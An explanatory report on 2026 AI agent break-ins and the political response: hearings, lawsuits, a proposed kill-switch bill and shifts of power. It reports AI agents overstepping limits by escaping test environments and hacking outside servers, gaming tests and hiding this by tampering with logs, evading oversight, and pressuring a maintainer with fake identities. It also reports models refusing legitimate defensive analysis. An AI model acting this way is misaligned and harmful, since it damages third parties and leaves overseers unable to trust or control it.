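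If automation does remove the human check, fewer attempts would fail the way the Soviet coup did, with the attackers' own forces holding back. People would have to stop other attempts by cutting power and networks, causing the harms Gruetzemacher and Vermeer describe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a successful coup as a historical parallel to a sudden AI takeover. In Chile in September 1973, the armed forces overthrew an elected president who could do little to stop them, and the dictatorship that followed lasted seventeen years.

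## What followed the AI security incidents of 2026

In several cases in 2026, AI models under test broke into the computers of outside organizations. No AI system tried to seize power that year, and these break-ins were the nearest events to such an attempt. They were far too small to show what a failed takeover would do to a state. But afterwards people had to decide whom to blame, whom to trust and who should have more power, as they did after the coup of August 1991.

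### The break-ins

OpenAI had set thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own) to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents ran on an unreleased model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release on 9 July. Some got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the two companies identified OpenAI's models as the source on 21 July.

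The agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, as Fortune (2026) reported. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things." IST thinks the agents in all of that summer's cases were trying to finish their task, or appear to have finished it, and had no broader goal.

The part that most resembles a conspiracy came out later, when Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter said the agents had found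 ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days hiding it, partly by interfering with logs. Hundreds of agents were therefore working together to deceive the people in charge of them. But the deception concerned test results, and Painter did not describe any attempt to take lasting control.

OpenAI missed an early chance to stop the agents. A monitoring tool had flagged the message board on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into an account at another service and a Modal Labs customer's systems.

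OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organizations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In one run, software that Claude had put online ran on fifteen strangers' computers. Claude had noted in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay," then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

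On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported seventeen unsanctioned actions in its own tests, fifteen by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

IST rates the incidents at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 5. Stix and colleagues would probably class them as deviations, their mildest category.

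### Why earlier incidents drew little reaction

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from early August, describes several earlier cases that might have caused the same alarm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages, but Congress held only one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. That winter an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of its test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to.

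The essay attributes the difference largely to presentation. In July the companies themselves stressed that the incidents mattered, but Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document, and the details of the Mexican attack came from little-known security firms. This explanation fits the Mythos case well but not the Chinese one. Anthropic announced that case prominently, and most people had still forgotten it by the new year.

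Blame may explain more. When hackers use an AI model, people can be angry with a criminal or a foreign government. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so only OpenAI could be held responsible. The Mythos escape had no human attacker either, but apparently no other company had to clean up after it. This is an inference, though the official letters that followed did go to OpenAI.

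Many people had also distrusted the warnings because, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) note in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, some of the loudest came from AI companies, whose claims of danger also advertised how capable their models were. But by July, American officials were already worried. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Kahn and Forlini that the breach might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers with its ability to find security flaws.

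### Letters, a hearing and two lawsuits

On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the incident.

The Senate inquiry began more than a month later and had several causes. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave Altman until 1 October to answer sixteen questions. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and objected that the company had redacted important details from its report on the breach. His letter also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Another researcher,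 Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible competition between the companies. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were reacting to Coxon as well as to the breach.

Hawley argued at his hearing on 30 September, where Altman declined to appear, that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that negligence and product-liability law might already allow this, but that criminal law fits such cases badly because it usually requires proof of human intent. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, for cases in which AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never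 report many incidents.

The senators disagreed about whether slowing down would help China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that the United States would fall behind if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its economy. His point matters because Tan's model of the race assumes an equally reckless rival. But it only partly answers Ernst, since China could control its companies' agents tightly and still race to build stronger ones.

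The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group seeks no damages, only a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the group's claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." OpenAI accepted that the breach was serious but called the suit "completely without merit." If the group's reading of the law is right, the order would mostly repeat an existing prohibition, but a judge could more easily punish a second breach.

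On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious lawsuit, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

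### What the companies stopped doing

Most restrictions that took effect after July were ones the companies placed on themselves. In August, OpenAI tightened its test environments and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That was the stated reason, though the breach may also have made OpenAI more cautious. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

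Anthropic reported more cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes another break-in less likely, but it probably also makes it harder to learn how a model will behave online before customers use it there.

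The companies can reverse these decisions at any time. OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" and will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. International approaches would bind it more firmly, but governments and rivals would have to agree to them.

### Powers proposed and powers transferred

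The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government a new power to shut down AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July. Companies that sell access to the largest models would have to keep the technical means to stop them, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company under an order could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

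The breach drew attention to the bill but probably did not inspire it. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

The bill might not have applied to the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and that the breach began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But it does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI would have had a good defense.

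In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals partly with whether Washington or the states should regulate AI developers. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In August, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing AI systems because of the breach (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, published an outline of a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but no new text had appeared by the end of the month.

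The largest actual transfer of power began in June, before the breach. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test their models for 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some people involved had wanted to make the tests mandatory, but the order expressly did not authorize a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely in July, after talks with officials.

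*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the president now controls the release of new models without a law that allows it. The center is a liberal think tank critical of Trump, and the administration denies running a licensing system. But OpenAI said it had held back its model at the government's request. The government completed the rules for its voluntary program in August but still had not published them by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

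| Power | Who would gain it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying or limiting a model's release | the White House, from AI companies | in use since June; rules unpublished in October |
| Ordering a shutdown after an incident | the Department of Homeland Security, from AI companies | proposed; in a House committee in late November |
| Setting rules on audits and incident reports | the federal government, from the states | proposed; sponsor revising the bill in November |
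| Pausing advanced AI until a regulator sets safety rules | a federal regulator, from AI companies | Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September |
| Barring OpenAI's agents from others' systems | a California court | lawsuit filed on 29 September |
| Blocking development of the most advanced models | a court in San Francisco, from five companies | lawsuit filed on 12 November |
| Demanding OpenAI's records and answers | nobody new; Congress and the states already had it | used since August |

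Authority moved from AI companies to the White House because of what Mythos could do, not because of a defeated attack. In 1991, by contrast, Yeltsin took over most of the Union's ministries because of the coup. The White House already had its new role before the July breach, though the breach may have made that role harder to reverse.

### Who gained and who lost

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, largely with its own AI tools, but gained far less authority from this than Yeltsin did from stopping the coup. It gained an audience for its views on open models, which anyone can download and run. American models had refused to help the company analyze the attack because its requests looked like hacking, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from China. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions.

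Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants American policy to support open models so that companies and agencies do not have to rely on Chinese ones. Robert Trager, of Oxford, thinks governments are more likely to restrict open models and would then have to defend companies themselves. If he is right, the breach could eventually shift some responsibility for cyber defense from companies to the state.

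No institution seems to have lost its function because of the breach. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, tightened its controls and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Jake Williams, a security researcher, called the breach a "total loss of trust moment" and asked why any business would give OpenAI sensitive data again. He said this within a day or so of OpenAI's disclosure, before anyone could know how OpenAI's customers would react.

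The clearest interruption of an AI service came in June, when the export controls forced Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable for everyone, including its own employees, for about two weeks. A precaution caused the disruption, as in Gruetzemacher's account of emergency shutdowns.

OpenAI kept a good deal of control over the investigation of its own failure. It engaged the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior, but Solender and Curi describe the groups' review as incomplete and limited in scope. METR said it was answering specific questions, not looking for every cause. Congress therefore had to rely heavily on OpenAI's account while it decided whether to give the government more power over the company.

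No company or country appears to have left a shared arrangement over the incidents. Coxon left Anthropic, but he was one employee. The American states slightly resemble the Soviet republics, because fifteen attorneys general acted without waiting for Washington and some members of Congress want to protect the states' right to make their own AI rules. But the dispute over state rules began before the breach. Lieu said in December 2025 that federal rules could replace state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard. The states are also trying to keep powers they already have.
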